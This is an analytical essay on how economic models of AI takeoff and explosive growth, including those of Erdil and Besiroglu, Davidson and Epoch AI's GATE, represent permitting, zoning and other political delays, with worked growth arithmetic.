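# How models of AI takeoff and explosive growth treat regulatory and political delays

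## Background: two routes to fast growth and the ways a delay can slow them

Models of AI takeoff and explosive growth estimate how fast technology and production would expand once machines can do the work that people do today. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which its effects on the economy accelerate sharply. Explosive growth means world output growing by 30% a year or more, about ten times the usual rate in rich countries. Researchers describe two main routes to it. In the software route, AI systems improve AI software on existing computing hardware. In the industrial route, automated factories and robots build more factories and robots at an accelerating pace, which some of these researchers call an industrial explosion.

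The industrial route needs a great deal of construction, which requires permission. A chip plant, mine or power line must go through permits, environmental reviews, zoning decisions and grid-connection studies, and the time these take is the project's approval time. Neighbours may also sue, a town may vote the project down, or the law may have to change first. Here, consent lag means all delay that comes from needing public agreement. How much it slows growth depends on where in the growth process it occurs.

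### Why machine workers would change growth

A rich country can turn part of its output into new machines, but not into new workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, call labour "non-accumulable" because reinvestment does not add to it. Production depends heavily on labour, so extra machines and factories run short of people to operate them. According to Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of what they invest only replaces worn-out equipment.

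Rich economies have grown anyway, because better technology makes each worker more productive. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models, put that improvement at about 2% a year. They then write down the extreme case in which a machine can replace a person at any task:

Y = AK + BL

Y is output, K the number of machines, L the number of workers, A the productivity of each machine, and B the productivity of each worker. A is now "how many machines a machine can build per year". Even if L is fixed, the machines multiply as long as their owners reinvest, and human labour comes to contribute a negligible share of output.

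None of this requires a new invention after the robots. It depends on constant returns to scale, the assumption that twice the workers with twice the tools produce about twice as much. Benjamin Todd calls this assumption widely accepted in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. If the machines also do research, A rises too, and the growth rate climbs instead of holding steady. Trammell and Korinek give the example of a robot population that doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

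But the reinvestment has to be financed, and *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines where the money comes from. Wages fund part of today's saving, and automation can change that, so the process sustains itself only once income from capital and artificial labour generates enough saving to maintain and extend automation. Delays can also reduce this saving, because a plant left idle until its permit is granted earns nothing to reinvest.

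### The feedback loops

The software loop needs no new buildings. AI systems do AI research and improve the algorithms, which lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. According to 80,000 Hours, whether this loop accelerates depends on whether doubling research effort, with the number of chips held constant, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. Estimates from past research are consistent with either answer. If quality does at least double, the result could be a software-only takeoff, which would happen on existing hardware.

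Chips add two more feedback loops, because AI can help design better chips and revenue from AI can pay for more of them. Past returns to chip research were very high. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold. Design work happens on computers, but a fabrication plant still has to make the chips, sometimes with new equipment. Making many more chips requires new plants, data centres to house the chips and power stations to run them.

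The last loop runs through robots and factories and consists almost entirely of construction, although its early part could happen in existing buildings. Todd suggests that the car industry, which makes about 90 million cars a year, could convert its plants to produce between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an institute in Oxford, describes an even less demanding stage before that one, in which AI systems direct human manual workers, run firms better and free office staff for physical jobs. Together these changes might raise physical output about tenfold. After that, the economy needs robots that can do all physical work, and eventually new sites to put them on.

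Forethought expects the industrial loop to start later than the software loop and to run more slowly at first. Physical tasks are harder to automate, partly because data on how people do them is expensive to collect. Robots also take longer to copy than software. A company that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies at once, but building a million units of even a perfect humanoid robot would take years.

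The industrial loop is slower than the software loop but may be more dependable. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. Todd's explanation is that research on algorithms probably runs into diminishing returns fairly soon, while factories can keep building factories until they reach physical limits. The industrial loop therefore has the stronger economic case, but it also needs far more permits than software progress does.

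### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the proportional increase per year, and a doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double. For growth that compounds continuously at a rate g, the doubling time is 0.693 divided by g. A cluster of automated factories that produces 100 units a year and grows at a rate of 0.35 doubles its output every two years, so it makes 200 units in year two, 400 in year four and 3,200 in year ten. An ordinary rich economy growing at 0.03 takes 23 years to double.

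The threshold for explosive growth is 30% a year, or a doubling every 2.6 years. Published estimates of the doubling time for a fully automated industrial economy tend to be shorter, at around one year.

Growth at a constant rate is exponential. Forethought points out that the rate stays constant only while robot technology does, because robots that are twice as easy to make multiply twice as fast. Its researchers guess from cost trends in other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled.

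### Six forms of political delay

A growth model can represent a political delay as a later start date, a lag between investment and output, an added cost of expanding fast, a cap on approvals per year, a task or sector closed to automation, or a chance of outright prohibition. These affect the growth path very differently. The table applies one example of each to the factory cluster above. The sizes of the delays are arbitrary, so the table does not rank them by severity, but the change from year 10 to year 20 shows the shape of each path.

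| Delay | Output in year 10 | Output in year 20 | Shape of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,200 | 102,400 | Exponential |
| Growth starts two years later | 1,600 | 51,200 | Exponential, same rate |
| Investment takes 2.9 years on average to yield output | about 850 | about 7,250 | Exponential, lower rate |
| Haste adds 50% to the cost of each plant | about 1,010 | about 10,200 | Exponential, lower rate |
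| Authorities approve at most 50 units of new capacity a year | about 590 | about 1,090 | Linear once the cap binds |
| One task in 20 stays closed to machines | 2,000 | 2,000 | Exponential, then flat |
| Prohibition | 100 | 100 | Flat |

If a country takes two years to legalise driverless construction machinery and then doesn't restrict builders further, its growth comes two years later but is just as fast. Binder treats slow adoption of the technology this way, as something that at worst postpones an industrial explosion. Binder argues that a delay of a few years matters little next to the uncertainty over whether artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost) arrives in 2030 or 2050. The delay would matter between rivals, however, since by Binder's estimate a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production.

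A permit required for every new plant, by contrast, delays each round of reinvestment, so it acts like a construction lag, the time between committing materials to a building or machine and its first useful output. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion* (2026), a series on the physical limits to growth, gives the example of a two-year building project in an economy growing at 0.8 a year. Tying up materials in that project means forgoing more than a doubling of output before it opens. In an economy growing at 3%, the same two years would mean forgoing about 6%. Growth remains exponential but at a lower rate, and a given lag reduces growth more when the economy could otherwise grow faster.

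Erdil and Besiroglu tested this in an appendix by letting investment respond to saving only gradually. When the average lag equals one divided by the undelayed growth rate, the growth rate falls to about 62% of its undelayed value, the ratio used in the table's lag row. They concluded that they could safely ignore an effect of this size, given how uncertain their other inputs were. That is reasonable for judging whether growth could be explosive at all, but much less so for estimating how large the automated economy will be on a given date, since after twenty years the lagged cluster in the table is about one-fourteenth the size of the unhindered one.

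Models can also represent delay as a higher cost of building quickly. *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI automation by the research group Epoch AI, includes adjustment costs for both computing hardware and other capital. Adjustment costs are economists' standard way to represent the fact that building quickly costs more per unit than building slowly. Forethought gives the example of a new factory, which takes one to two years to build today. Doubling the number of robots in five months would require building factories in weeks, at a much higher cost. Politics can raise the cost further, for example when a developer in a hurry pays for lawyers or compensates a town. If the extra cost depends on the percentage by which capacity grows each year, growth stays exponential but at a lower rate. If it depends on the total amount built each year, perhaps because developers run short of willing towns,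 the growth rate keeps falling as the economy gets bigger.

An approval cap is a limit on how much new capacity authorities approve per year, however many applications they receive. A planning office with a fixed staff could impose one unintentionally. Once applications exceed the cap, the economy adds the same amount every year, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If plants wear out and their replacements need approval too, even this linear growth eventually stops.

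There is some reason to expect caps of this kind. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an "asymmetric acceleration" in which technology speeds up while people, and institutions with rigid schedules, do not. But a cap can rise. If officials raise it by a fixed percentage each year, growth can continue at that percentage, and if an authority automates its reviews, it may impose only a lag.

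Closing a task to machines produces a ceiling. Erdil and Besiroglu mention laws that would bar AI from courtrooms or hospitals without adequate human supervision. Their model of such bottlenecks treats the economy as a set of tasks that all contribute to output, supposes that machines make every open task practically free, and moves the displaced workers into the closed ones. Output then rises by a factor of

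f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

where f is the closed share of tasks and ρ is a negative number that measures how poorly one task substitutes for another. With a tenth of tasks closed and ρ at −1, output rises 100-fold. With a quarter closed and ρ at −2, it rises eightfold. Binder's version, in which humans keep one task in 20 and production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, matches the formula's limit when tasks cannot replace each other at all. Binder expects that machines would have learned the missing tasks by then, which is an answer to a technical gap and does nothing about a legal one.

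Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give bottlenecks more weight. They fit a task-based model to important sectors of the US economy and argue that "weak links" tame the growth explosion. How much bottlenecks limit growth depends on two further assumptions. The first is whether displaced workers can move to other tasks. GATE covers both smooth reallocation and the opposite case, in which workers who lose their tasks leave the labour force for good. The second is which sector the law closes to automation. Trammell and Korinek show that self-replicating machines can drive rapid growth even if they substitute less well for people in making consumer goods, so long as they can make capital goods. A ban on robot babysitters would hardly slow the factories, but a rule that only licensed humans may wire a building could hold up every factory.

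Outright prohibition stops growth only in the places that adopt it. Suppose that countries with nine-tenths of world output ban the machines and stop growing, while the output of the remaining countries doubles every two years. The smaller group overtakes the larger one in a little over six years. Binder uses this kind of arithmetic to argue that regulation would slow deployment but that a complete stop is very hard to achieve. A forecaster who gives prohibition a 30% chance should report one forecast with it and one without, because an average of the two would describe neither outcome.

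### Possible growth and expected growth

In *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder computes the maximum rate at which an economy could grow if machines had already replaced human labour and all output were reinvested. Actual growth would be lower, if only because people consume part of what the economy makes. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), remarked that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

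Trammell and Korinek decline to assign probabilities to their scenarios, but Erdil and Besiroglu do give an estimate. They find that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace human labour across most or all tasks. Yet they rate explosive growth this century, given that such AI arrives, only "about as likely as not", which they define as 33% to 66%. Their estimate is lower than the models imply partly because they doubt the models hold so far outside past experience, and partly because of possible regulation. Their equations include investment lags, which lower the growth rate, but they account for regulation outside the equations, by lowering the probability of explosive growth.

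The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* accepts that AI will speed up growth, but differs from the forecasts "by orders of magnitude" on how much. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that most economists remain sceptical, but replies that they usually model AI as a tool that complements workers, when the question is what happens if AI replaces them. Binder goes further and reads the standard prediction of slow growth as an implicit prediction that full automation will not happen. But an economist could also predict slow growth because they expect permits to be slow, even if the robots work well.

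## Growth theory: regulation as an objection outside the equations

Growth theorists who write about AI usually discuss regulation after the mathematics, as a reason their equations might not apply. Erdil and Besiroglu, for example, work out how fast an economy with AI workers would grow, then go through nine objections, starting with regulation.

### The growth equations

Their more ambitious model describes output with one equation:

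Y = AK^β

Y is output, and K is the stock of capital, including the computers that run AI workers. A is total factor productivity, a measure of how much output the economy gets from a given stock of capital. If β is 1, twice the capital yields twice the output; if β is lower, it yields less than twice. Research raises A, but ideas get harder to find:

(1/A) dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ) I^λ

I is spending on research, λ measures how much faster progress goes when that spending rises, and φ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the long run, doubling research spending multiplies A by 2^(λ/φ). An economy that doubles its capital and its research together will therefore more than double its output if

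λ/φ + β > 1

When this holds, growth keeps accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, whose work on US research productivity implies a value of about 0.32. At that value, growth accelerates for any β above 0.68. If β is 1, doubling all inputs multiplies output by 2.5.

A simpler version leaves out research and assumes constant returns to scale:

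Y = A L^0.7 K^0.3

L counts workers, human or digital. The economy saves a share s of its output and spends it on machines and AI workers, and c is the cost in dollars of enough computing hardware to do one person's work. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ 150,000 × s^(10/7)

Erdil and Besiroglu put c at about $15,000, assuming that AI software will be as efficient as the human brain, which they take to perform 10^15 operations a second. At that value, the economy needs to save about 20% of its output, which is ordinary for a Western country and well below the rates in China or Singapore.

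The 20% figure is sensitive to its inputs. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the economy would have to save everything it produces. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth would then look unlikely at current hardware prices, though they expect those prices to fall. The figure also leaves out the price of robots. Adding one industrial robot per AI worker, at the roughly $100,000 they mention, would raise the required saving rate to about 83%.

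In both versions, all savings immediately become new machines and AI workers, so neither includes a way for an authority to refuse or delay a project.

### Their case that regulation will not stop growth

Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "unlikely" (a probability of 10% to 33%) that regulation will block explosive growth. They give four other objections the same rating and call the remaining four "very unlikely" (1% to 10%). If the nine objections were independent, and each had a probability of 20% or 5% depending on its rating, the chance that none of them holds would be 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth at roughly even because they expect the objections to fail together, since AI that is clever enough to get around one bottleneck can probably get around others. This argument is more convincing for technical bottlenecks than for political ones, because cleverer AI might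 find a substitute for a scarce metal but might also frighten more people into supporting restrictions.

They discuss regulation of AI itself. They say a government could slow AI's economic impact by restricting large training runs, prohibiting AI in certain activities, or using copyright law to withhold training data. They don't discuss zoning, environmental review, grid connections or any other approval that a factory or power station needs. They come closest in remarking that the large physical footprint of AI computing makes it easier to regulate.

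They doubt that such rules would last, partly because training costs keep falling. They cite estimates that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given image recognition result every 9 to 16 months, and chips get cheaper too. A limit on training would have to cover ever smaller projects, and enforcing it could eventually require surveillance on an unprecedented scale. But a large AI workforce would still be hard to hide. At $15,000 of hardware each, digital workers equal in number to the US labour force of 165 million would need about $2.5 trillion of computers. Regulators could still find data centres and steelworks even if they could not find a hobbyist's training run.

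Erdil and Besiroglu's broadest argument is that AI able to replace human labour might raise output by several orders of magnitude, which would give governments and firms strong reasons to remove any rule in the way. Yet the people who gain from a project are often not the people who can stop it. Residents voting on a chip plant would consider their own water, noise and tax revenue far more than the plant's contribution to world output. A very profitable developer could afford to compensate them generously, but someone would have to negotiate this for each site. Erdil and Besiroglu say it is an open question how a technology's value affects the strength of regulation against it.

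They also compare AI with nuclear technology, and expect its regulation to look more like nuclear arms control than like the regulation of nuclear power. Arms control has not stopped proliferation, because a state without nuclear weapons may be at the mercy of one that has them. AI could bring a similar military advantage and far more economic value than nuclear electricity. The comparison is reasonable for a government's decision whether to develop advanced AI at all, but weaker for construction. A nuclear arsenal needs only a few sites, which the state owns and can exempt from ordinary planning law, whereas an industrial explosion needs mines, factories and power lines in thousands of places, most of them probably privately owned. Each factory, like each nuclear power station, would need a site and a licence, so construction could be slow even if the government badly wants AI.

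Erdil and Besiroglu's historical precedent is England's attempt to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution to itself. The country banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting key machines. Drawing on the historian David Jeremy, they write that smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s, until the government saw the bans as futile and repealed them. The episode is good evidence that a valuable technology crosses borders. But the bans were protectionist. They were meant to stop foreigners from using the machines, and they left English mill owners free to build. The episode is therefore little help in predicting what happens when people object to a mill near their homes, since smuggling a blueprint abroad doesn't secure a place to build the factory.

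Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation may delay the effects of AI, but ask whether it could hold growth near historical rates for several decades. By that test, regulation that delayed explosive growth by ten years would have failed to block it. Their headline estimate covers the whole century, so it would hardly change if permitting delays pushed the acceleration from the 2030s into the 2040s.

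### Why the investment-delay check does not cover permits

The closest the paper comes to modelling delay is its appendix on gradual investment, which uses the equation

dI/dt = η(sY − I)

where sY is current saving and I, now the investment that has actually taken effect, is a moving average of past saving with an average lag of 1/η.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider the resulting fall in the growth rate negligible, but it matters near the threshold for explosive growth. With a saving rate of 20%, growth without delay just reaches that threshold of 30% a year. An average lag of 3.3 years lowers it to about 18.5%, and the economy would have to save 40% of its output to get back to 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu write that delays have little effect unless the average lag is much longer than 18 months. They seem to have used the reciprocal of a constant, since their own cost estimates give a figure of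 about eight months. They also think real lags are probably a few years.

Even with the right constant, the equation would not test approval limits, because in it investment always follows saving after the same average wait. If the economy saves ten times as much, it eventually builds ten times as much. Permits would work like that only if planning offices, courts and grid operators could handle ten times as many applications without slowing down. Under an approval cap, investment (I) could not rise above a fixed amount, however large saving (sY) became. The equation also omits refusals. When a court stops a project for good, the developer may put the money elsewhere, but if acceptable sites are scarce, some of the economy's saving never becomes capital.

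The moving average also lets some of each investment take effect immediately. With an average lag of 3.3 years, about a quarter of an investment is productive within the first year. That may be realistic for a firm that adds machines a few at a time, but a plant that needs a permit to open produces nothing until the permit arrives.

### Davidson's earlier treatment

Erdil and Besiroglu build on Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* Davidson explains the acceleration of growth before about 1880 as a loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI workers could restore it, because an economy can use its output to make more of them, and they would produce more ideas.

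Regulation gets even less space here. It appears in a list of possible bottlenecks, alongside transporting materials, running physical experiments and the time people need to adjust to change. The term covers only rules on the use of AI systems. Davidson responds to the whole list at once, arguing that the incentives to remove bottlenecks would be huge and that it would be enough for one country to remove them.

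The arithmetic of the single-country argument is sound. If a country with a tenth of world output doubled its economy every year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, world growth would be about 13% in the first year and pass 30% in the third. The politics are harder, because the country would have to remove all the serious bottlenecks at about the same time, including those that its own towns and courts control, and would still need ores and equipment from places that have kept their rules.

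Davidson also argues from past growth rates. China's economy grew by almost 10% a year for four decades, so explosive growth of 30% a year would be only three times as fast, and people already manage companies that grow at that rate. But a company can grow that fast by hiring from other firms and renting existing buildings, which the world economy as a whole cannot do. Davidson puts the chance that some bottleneck prevents 30% growth at under 50%, but admits to having spent very little time on the question.

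### Critics who give institutions more weight

The economist Matt Clancy raised construction permits as an obstacle in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu in the magazine *Asterisk*. They discuss whether AI that can do most or all human tasks would lead to growth at ten times its usual rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu gives this a 65% chance and Clancy 10% to 20%. Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks", including planning permission and environmental impact assessments for new buildings, drug trials, clearance for autonomous aircraft, and licences for professions from law to plumbing. He expects governments to update these rules, but through slow democratic procedures. He doesn't think any single bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, so his argument depends on their combined effect.

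Clancy also describes a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones that can represent such obstacles in its equations. Suppose invention requires a large set of tasks, all essential, and each task takes 1% more work every year because ideas get harder to find. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, the people they free make up for the extra difficulty, and growth stays at 2%. Growth rises only if automation speeds up or becomes complete. If the law allows tasks to be automated more slowly than engineers learn to automate them, the pace of legal change sets the growth rate, so better robots alone don't raise it.

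Besiroglu answers that investors and researchers will concentrate on whichever tasks hold up growth, because those become the most valuable to automate. Besiroglu also argues that slow automation leaves more growth for later, since removing the last bottleneck lets the economy use everything that machines could already do. Both arguments apply to legal barriers as well as technical ones, although spending on lobbying has less predictable results than spending on engineering.

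Besiroglu grants that regulation has arguably slowed nuclear energy and human genetic engineering, but thinks these cases may be a poor guide to AI because its rewards are so much larger. Besiroglu also expects AI to change who makes the rules. If human labour loses most of its value, workers lose bargaining power, governments could automate the suppression of protest, and owners could put data centres far from cities, where they are harder to sabotage. The beneficiaries of growth might then write the regulations. Clancy objects that this argument assumes very powerful AI and then adds a theory of politics on top. If the bottlenecks keep AI weaker than Besiroglu expects, it never gains the influence needed to remove them. The objection has some force, but investors can lobby on the strength of expected profits before the growth arrives.

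The Foundation for American Innovation essay goes further and treats institutions as a main source of wealth. It notes that migrants from poor countries close more than 40% of the wage gap with native-born Americans as soon as they arrive. Their skills have not changed, so most of the immediate gain must come from the technology and institutions around them, which are both part of A in a growth equation.

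Erdil and Besiroglu's constant-returns model implicitly assumes that institutions would work as well at 30% growth, when firms wanted to build ten times as fast, as they do at 2% or 3%. They calculate the productivity constant A from US output, employment and capital in 2019, so A already reflects whatever effect American permits, courts and property law had on productivity that year. They then keep the same A at 30% growth. Erdil and Besiroglu say that theories which put institutions first should lower confidence that a larger workforce alone produces explosive growth, but they don't adjust the model to account for this.

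The essay questions whether existing institutions could survive such growth, and argues that anyone who expects growth to overcome regulation is implicitly forecasting "massive property rights violations" and a change of regime. It also argues that China's growth is a poor precedent because China started from a much lower base. The claim about property rights goes too far, since a legislature can shorten reviews or buy land compulsorily with compensation without a change of regime. But the essay is right that the forecast has a political component, because someone has to give up a power to object, and a growth model cannot explain why they would.

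Erdil and Besiroglu discussed the subject again in a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, after founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Erdil now said regulation seemed the strongest objection. He still found international competition and the economic incentives compelling, but said the world is surprisingly able to agree not to pursue certain technologies, such as human cloning. He thought a 10% to 20% chance of effective global coordination was not unreasonable, perhaps with sanctions against countries that defect. Such coordination, he thought, might only slow AI, but by enough to keep growth below the explosive threshold. Besiroglu replied that cloning is also much less valuable. Both were again discussing agreements about AI as a technology, which are separate from ordinary delays such as the years a country may take to approve a transmission line.

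In the same interview they complain that economists raise bottlenecks without numbers. Besiroglu estimates that a $30,000 AI chip running software as efficient as the brain could earn a human wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year, so it would pay for itself quickly enough for the economy to double in about a year. The demand for numbers is fair, but their own account of regulation includes no estimate of how long any approval takes. The payback time depends on such delays, because a chip earns nothing until it has a building and a power supply. If it waits two years for a grid connection, the payback time rises from a few months to more than two years.

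### Using growth theory to study political delay

Growth theory helps to work out how long a delay must last to matter. If automation eventually raises output a hundredfold, average growth reaches 30% a year only if the change takes less than about 18 years. For a ten-thousandfold rise, the limit is about 35 years. Erdil and Besiroglu apply the same reasoning to slow technical progress. They note that a ten-thousandfold rise over 80 years would not be explosive, and regard 30 to 40 years as the slowest plausible transition. Political resistance would therefore have to spread automation over decades to keep average growth below 30% a year, and growth could still be explosive for a few years near the end, as the last restrictions fell.

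The theory can also show which facts about politics matter most. A lag and an approval cap lead to very different growth paths, so a key fact is whether approvals rise with applications. Growth data cannot establish this, because they come from economies that have rarely grown by more than 10% a year. An equation may fit those data equally well whether the planning system could have handled ten times as many applications or was already near its limit. The evidence has to come from permit offices, courts and grid operators.

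## Takeoff simulations: adjustment costs in place of permits

Simulations that follow the economy year by year can include political delay more easily than growth equations can, because a modeller could add an approval time as an input. The simulation in Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) has no such input, and neither does *GATE*, Epoch AI's 2025 model. In GATE, building faster raises the cost per unit instead. This adjustment cost represents most of what makes rapid construction difficult, but it can represent a permit requirement only where builders can get permission by spending more.

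### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson asks how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. Davidson's model measures progress in effective compute, which is the number of computing operations multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. His best guess is that training the more capable AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the less capable one.

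The simulation, called the Full Takeoff Model, estimates how quickly the largest training run could grow by that factor. It tracks the quality of software, the computing power a dollar buys and the dollars spent on the run. As the product of the three rises, AI takes over more tasks, which speeds up research and raises GDP, leaving more money to spend on the next run. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the group coded the model and built a website where anyone can change its inputs.

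The largest training run can grow only so fast because investment rises at an assumed pace, research gets harder as it advances, tasks AI can't yet do slow the rest, and a single run can use only a limited share of the world's chips. With human investment alone, effective compute in the largest run grows about fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold once the run can't take a larger share of the chips. At these rates takeoff lasts about eight years. Modelling the bottlenecks in more detail lengthens it to 12 years, and letting AI automate research and production shortens it to five. When Davidson ran the model many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, the median takeoff lasted about three years.

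Permits could hardly slow the early, faster stretch, because moving existing chips into one training run requires no new buildings. They would matter later, when growth depends on making and housing more chips. But the framework ignores lags between developing and deploying AI, and "other delays", which Davidson lists among its limitations. The definition of takeoff also excludes much of what regulation affects. A task counts as readily automatable by AI if firms that made it a priority could profitably reorganise around it within a year. Firms need not have actually reorganised, so the simulated takeoff could finish while most workplaces still operate as before.

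Davidson then adjusted the simulated results by eye to account for the missing lags and for sudden jumps in capability that the model can't represent. The median stayed at about three years, but the 90th percentile rose from 12.5 years to 20 and the 10th fell from 0.8 years to 0.3. The lags presumably explain the longer upper tail, but because the adjustment was made by eye, we can't tell how many of the extra years come from political delays.

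### The investment loop in GATE

*GATE* models a similar process but calculates investment inside the model. In its feedback loop, spending on research, chips, chip plants and data centres raises the supply of effective compute, which is split between training more capable AI and running it. Beyond a threshold, each tenfold increase in training compute automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do them all at about 10^36.5 operations, compared with about 5 × 10^25 for the largest training run at the start of 2025. AI workers produce output alongside human workers, and some of that output pays for more chips.

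A single decision-maker, which economists call a social planner, divides world output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, and research on hardware and software. The planner maximises a typical household's welfare over time and by default knows the future course of automation. The model's developers present this as a benchmark with minimal market frictions and acknowledge that it omits competition between AI firms. It also omits the need for approval from neighbours, councils or courts, because the planner controls every site.

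In the default simulation of *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output, and the model predicts growth of 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho consider that growth rate extremely unlikely. They give three possible reasons why real investors spend so much less: firms capture only part of AI's benefits, automating physical work may prove costly, and investors may expect regulatory barriers or punitive taxes. They can't tell which of these matters most.

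### The price of building quickly

Adjustment costs are the main restraint on the planner's haste. If x is the capacity added in a year as a share of what already exists, the equations in *GATE* imply that each unit costs

((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χax)

times as much as it would if expansion were very slow. Here a is a timescale in years, and χ determines how steeply costs climb. The defaults are a = 1 and χ = 2 for ordinary capital, and a = 2 and χ = 4 for computing hardware, whose supply chain is harder to expand.

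| Capacity added in one year | Unit cost, ordinary capital | Unit cost, computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of existing stock | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 10 |
| 300% | 2.5 | 100 |

Adjustment costs are severe for computing hardware but mild for ordinary capital. At very high rates of expansion, spending 16 times as much buys only about twice as much new hardware. If the stock of ordinary capital grows by 30% a year, and another 6.5% is added to replace what wears out, each unit costs about 18% more than under very slow expansion.

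Epoch AI's documentation for the model overstates this friction. In its example, a year's investment equals the entire capital stock, and adjustment costs consume about 70% of that investment. The model's equation gives a loss of 27%, so the 70% is probably the share that survives. The documentation lists the compute needed for full automation, the range over which automation happens and the returns to research as the most influential inputs, but not adjustment costs.

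*GATE* takes its two-year timescale for computing hardware from *No Permits, No Fabs*, a 2021 policy brief by John VerWey on chip plants. In a sample of 635 projects from 1990 to 2020, plants took between 1.6 and 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from the start of construction to production. This measure excludes any approvals that come before construction. *GATE* also converts the two years into a price. New hardware is usable as soon as the planner pays for it, and the planner can double the stock within a year at ten times the usual unit cost.

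The one-year timescale for ordinary capital is at the low end of the one-to-three-year range that an earlier study estimated from British data for 1970 to 2000. British firms were subject to planning law in those decades, so the estimates may include some of its effects at ordinary rates of growth.

### How far the optional modules lower growth

*GATE* has three optional modules, all off by default. The research module makes the planner undervalue research, as private firms do when they capture only part of its benefits. The uncertainty module leaves investors unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do. The labour module stops displaced workers from moving to other tasks.

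Potlogea and Ho report that under default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. With all three modules on, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

In the simulations, the research module alone barely changes AI spending in 2025. Adding a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks lowers spending from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far above what investors actually spend.

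The labour module lowers the limit that the remaining human tasks place on the economy's effective labour. Under the model's default assumption that tasks substitute poorly for one another, practically free AI labour in 40% of tasks could raise effective labour 3.7-fold if displaced workers change tasks, but only 2.2-fold if they can't. When AI can do 90% of tasks, the limits are about 345-fold and 35-fold. Even the lower limit leaves room for very fast growth, and the *GATE* paper describes the effect of reallocation on the path of output as typically modest.

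### Regulation in the paper, the documentation and the reviews

The *GATE* paper leaves regulation for users to test or a later version to add. It suggests that users cap large training runs or tax hardware purchases, and says that researchers could extend the model to labour market regulation. Among the model's limitations, it lists the absence of rules that might restrict the automation of occupations such as lawyers and judges, which the developers hope to add. The model has no term for building permits, zoning, lawsuits or waits for grid connections. The paper acknowledges that electricity supply, chip manufacturing capacity and other infrastructure could limit computing in ways that adjustment costs miss, but it describes these as resource bottlenecks and does not mention approvals.

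Epoch AI's documentation describes no term for permits either, although some of the model's settings could represent political limits. For example, a user can stop automation at 80% of tasks, as if a law reserved the rest for people. Effective labour could still rise about 60-fold. The model also includes a fixed factor of production, such as land, which has no weight by default. At the maximum weight of 0.3, multiplying both capital and labour by 100 would raise output only 25-fold. That could roughly represent a permanent shortage of sites where building is allowed, but not the time a developer spends waiting for approval.

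Epoch AI also published two outside reviews, and neither mentions permits or regulation. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found the model too conservative, since even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than Greenblatt's median expectation. Greenblatt asked whether AI could help companies build chip plants much faster, through automation or perhaps by using nanotechnology to bypass the existing supply chain. Plants built in either way would still need sites and approvals.

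The other review, also on Epoch AI's website, says some of the assumptions about adjustment costs are controversial and need a clearer rationale. It recommends adding taxes and subsidies on investment, which it says would be easy and would make the model more useful for policy. A tax would work much like an adjustment cost, because a planner with enough money could pay it and keep building.

### Whether money can replace a permit

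An adjustment cost can have the same effect as a fixed wait when growth is steady. Suppose every plant needs two years of approvals and the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.3 a year. Today's spending pays for the plants that will open in two years, when 1.82 times as many will open as today. Spending per plant opened is therefore 82% higher than it would be without the wait, as if each plant cost that much more.

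By this measure, the 18% surcharge on ordinary capital in *GATE* equals a wait of only about seven months. The surcharge on computing hardware at the same growth rate equals a wait of about five years, if chips stop improving. The hardware surcharge may therefore already be large enough to cover construction and a long approval process for chip plants. The surcharge on mines, power lines and ordinary factories is too small to cover even a year of construction.

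Adjustment costs stop resembling permit delays when demand jumps. A planner who suddenly wants twice as much computing can have it this year by paying a higher price, but a developer facing a two-year review gets nothing before the third year, whatever the budget.

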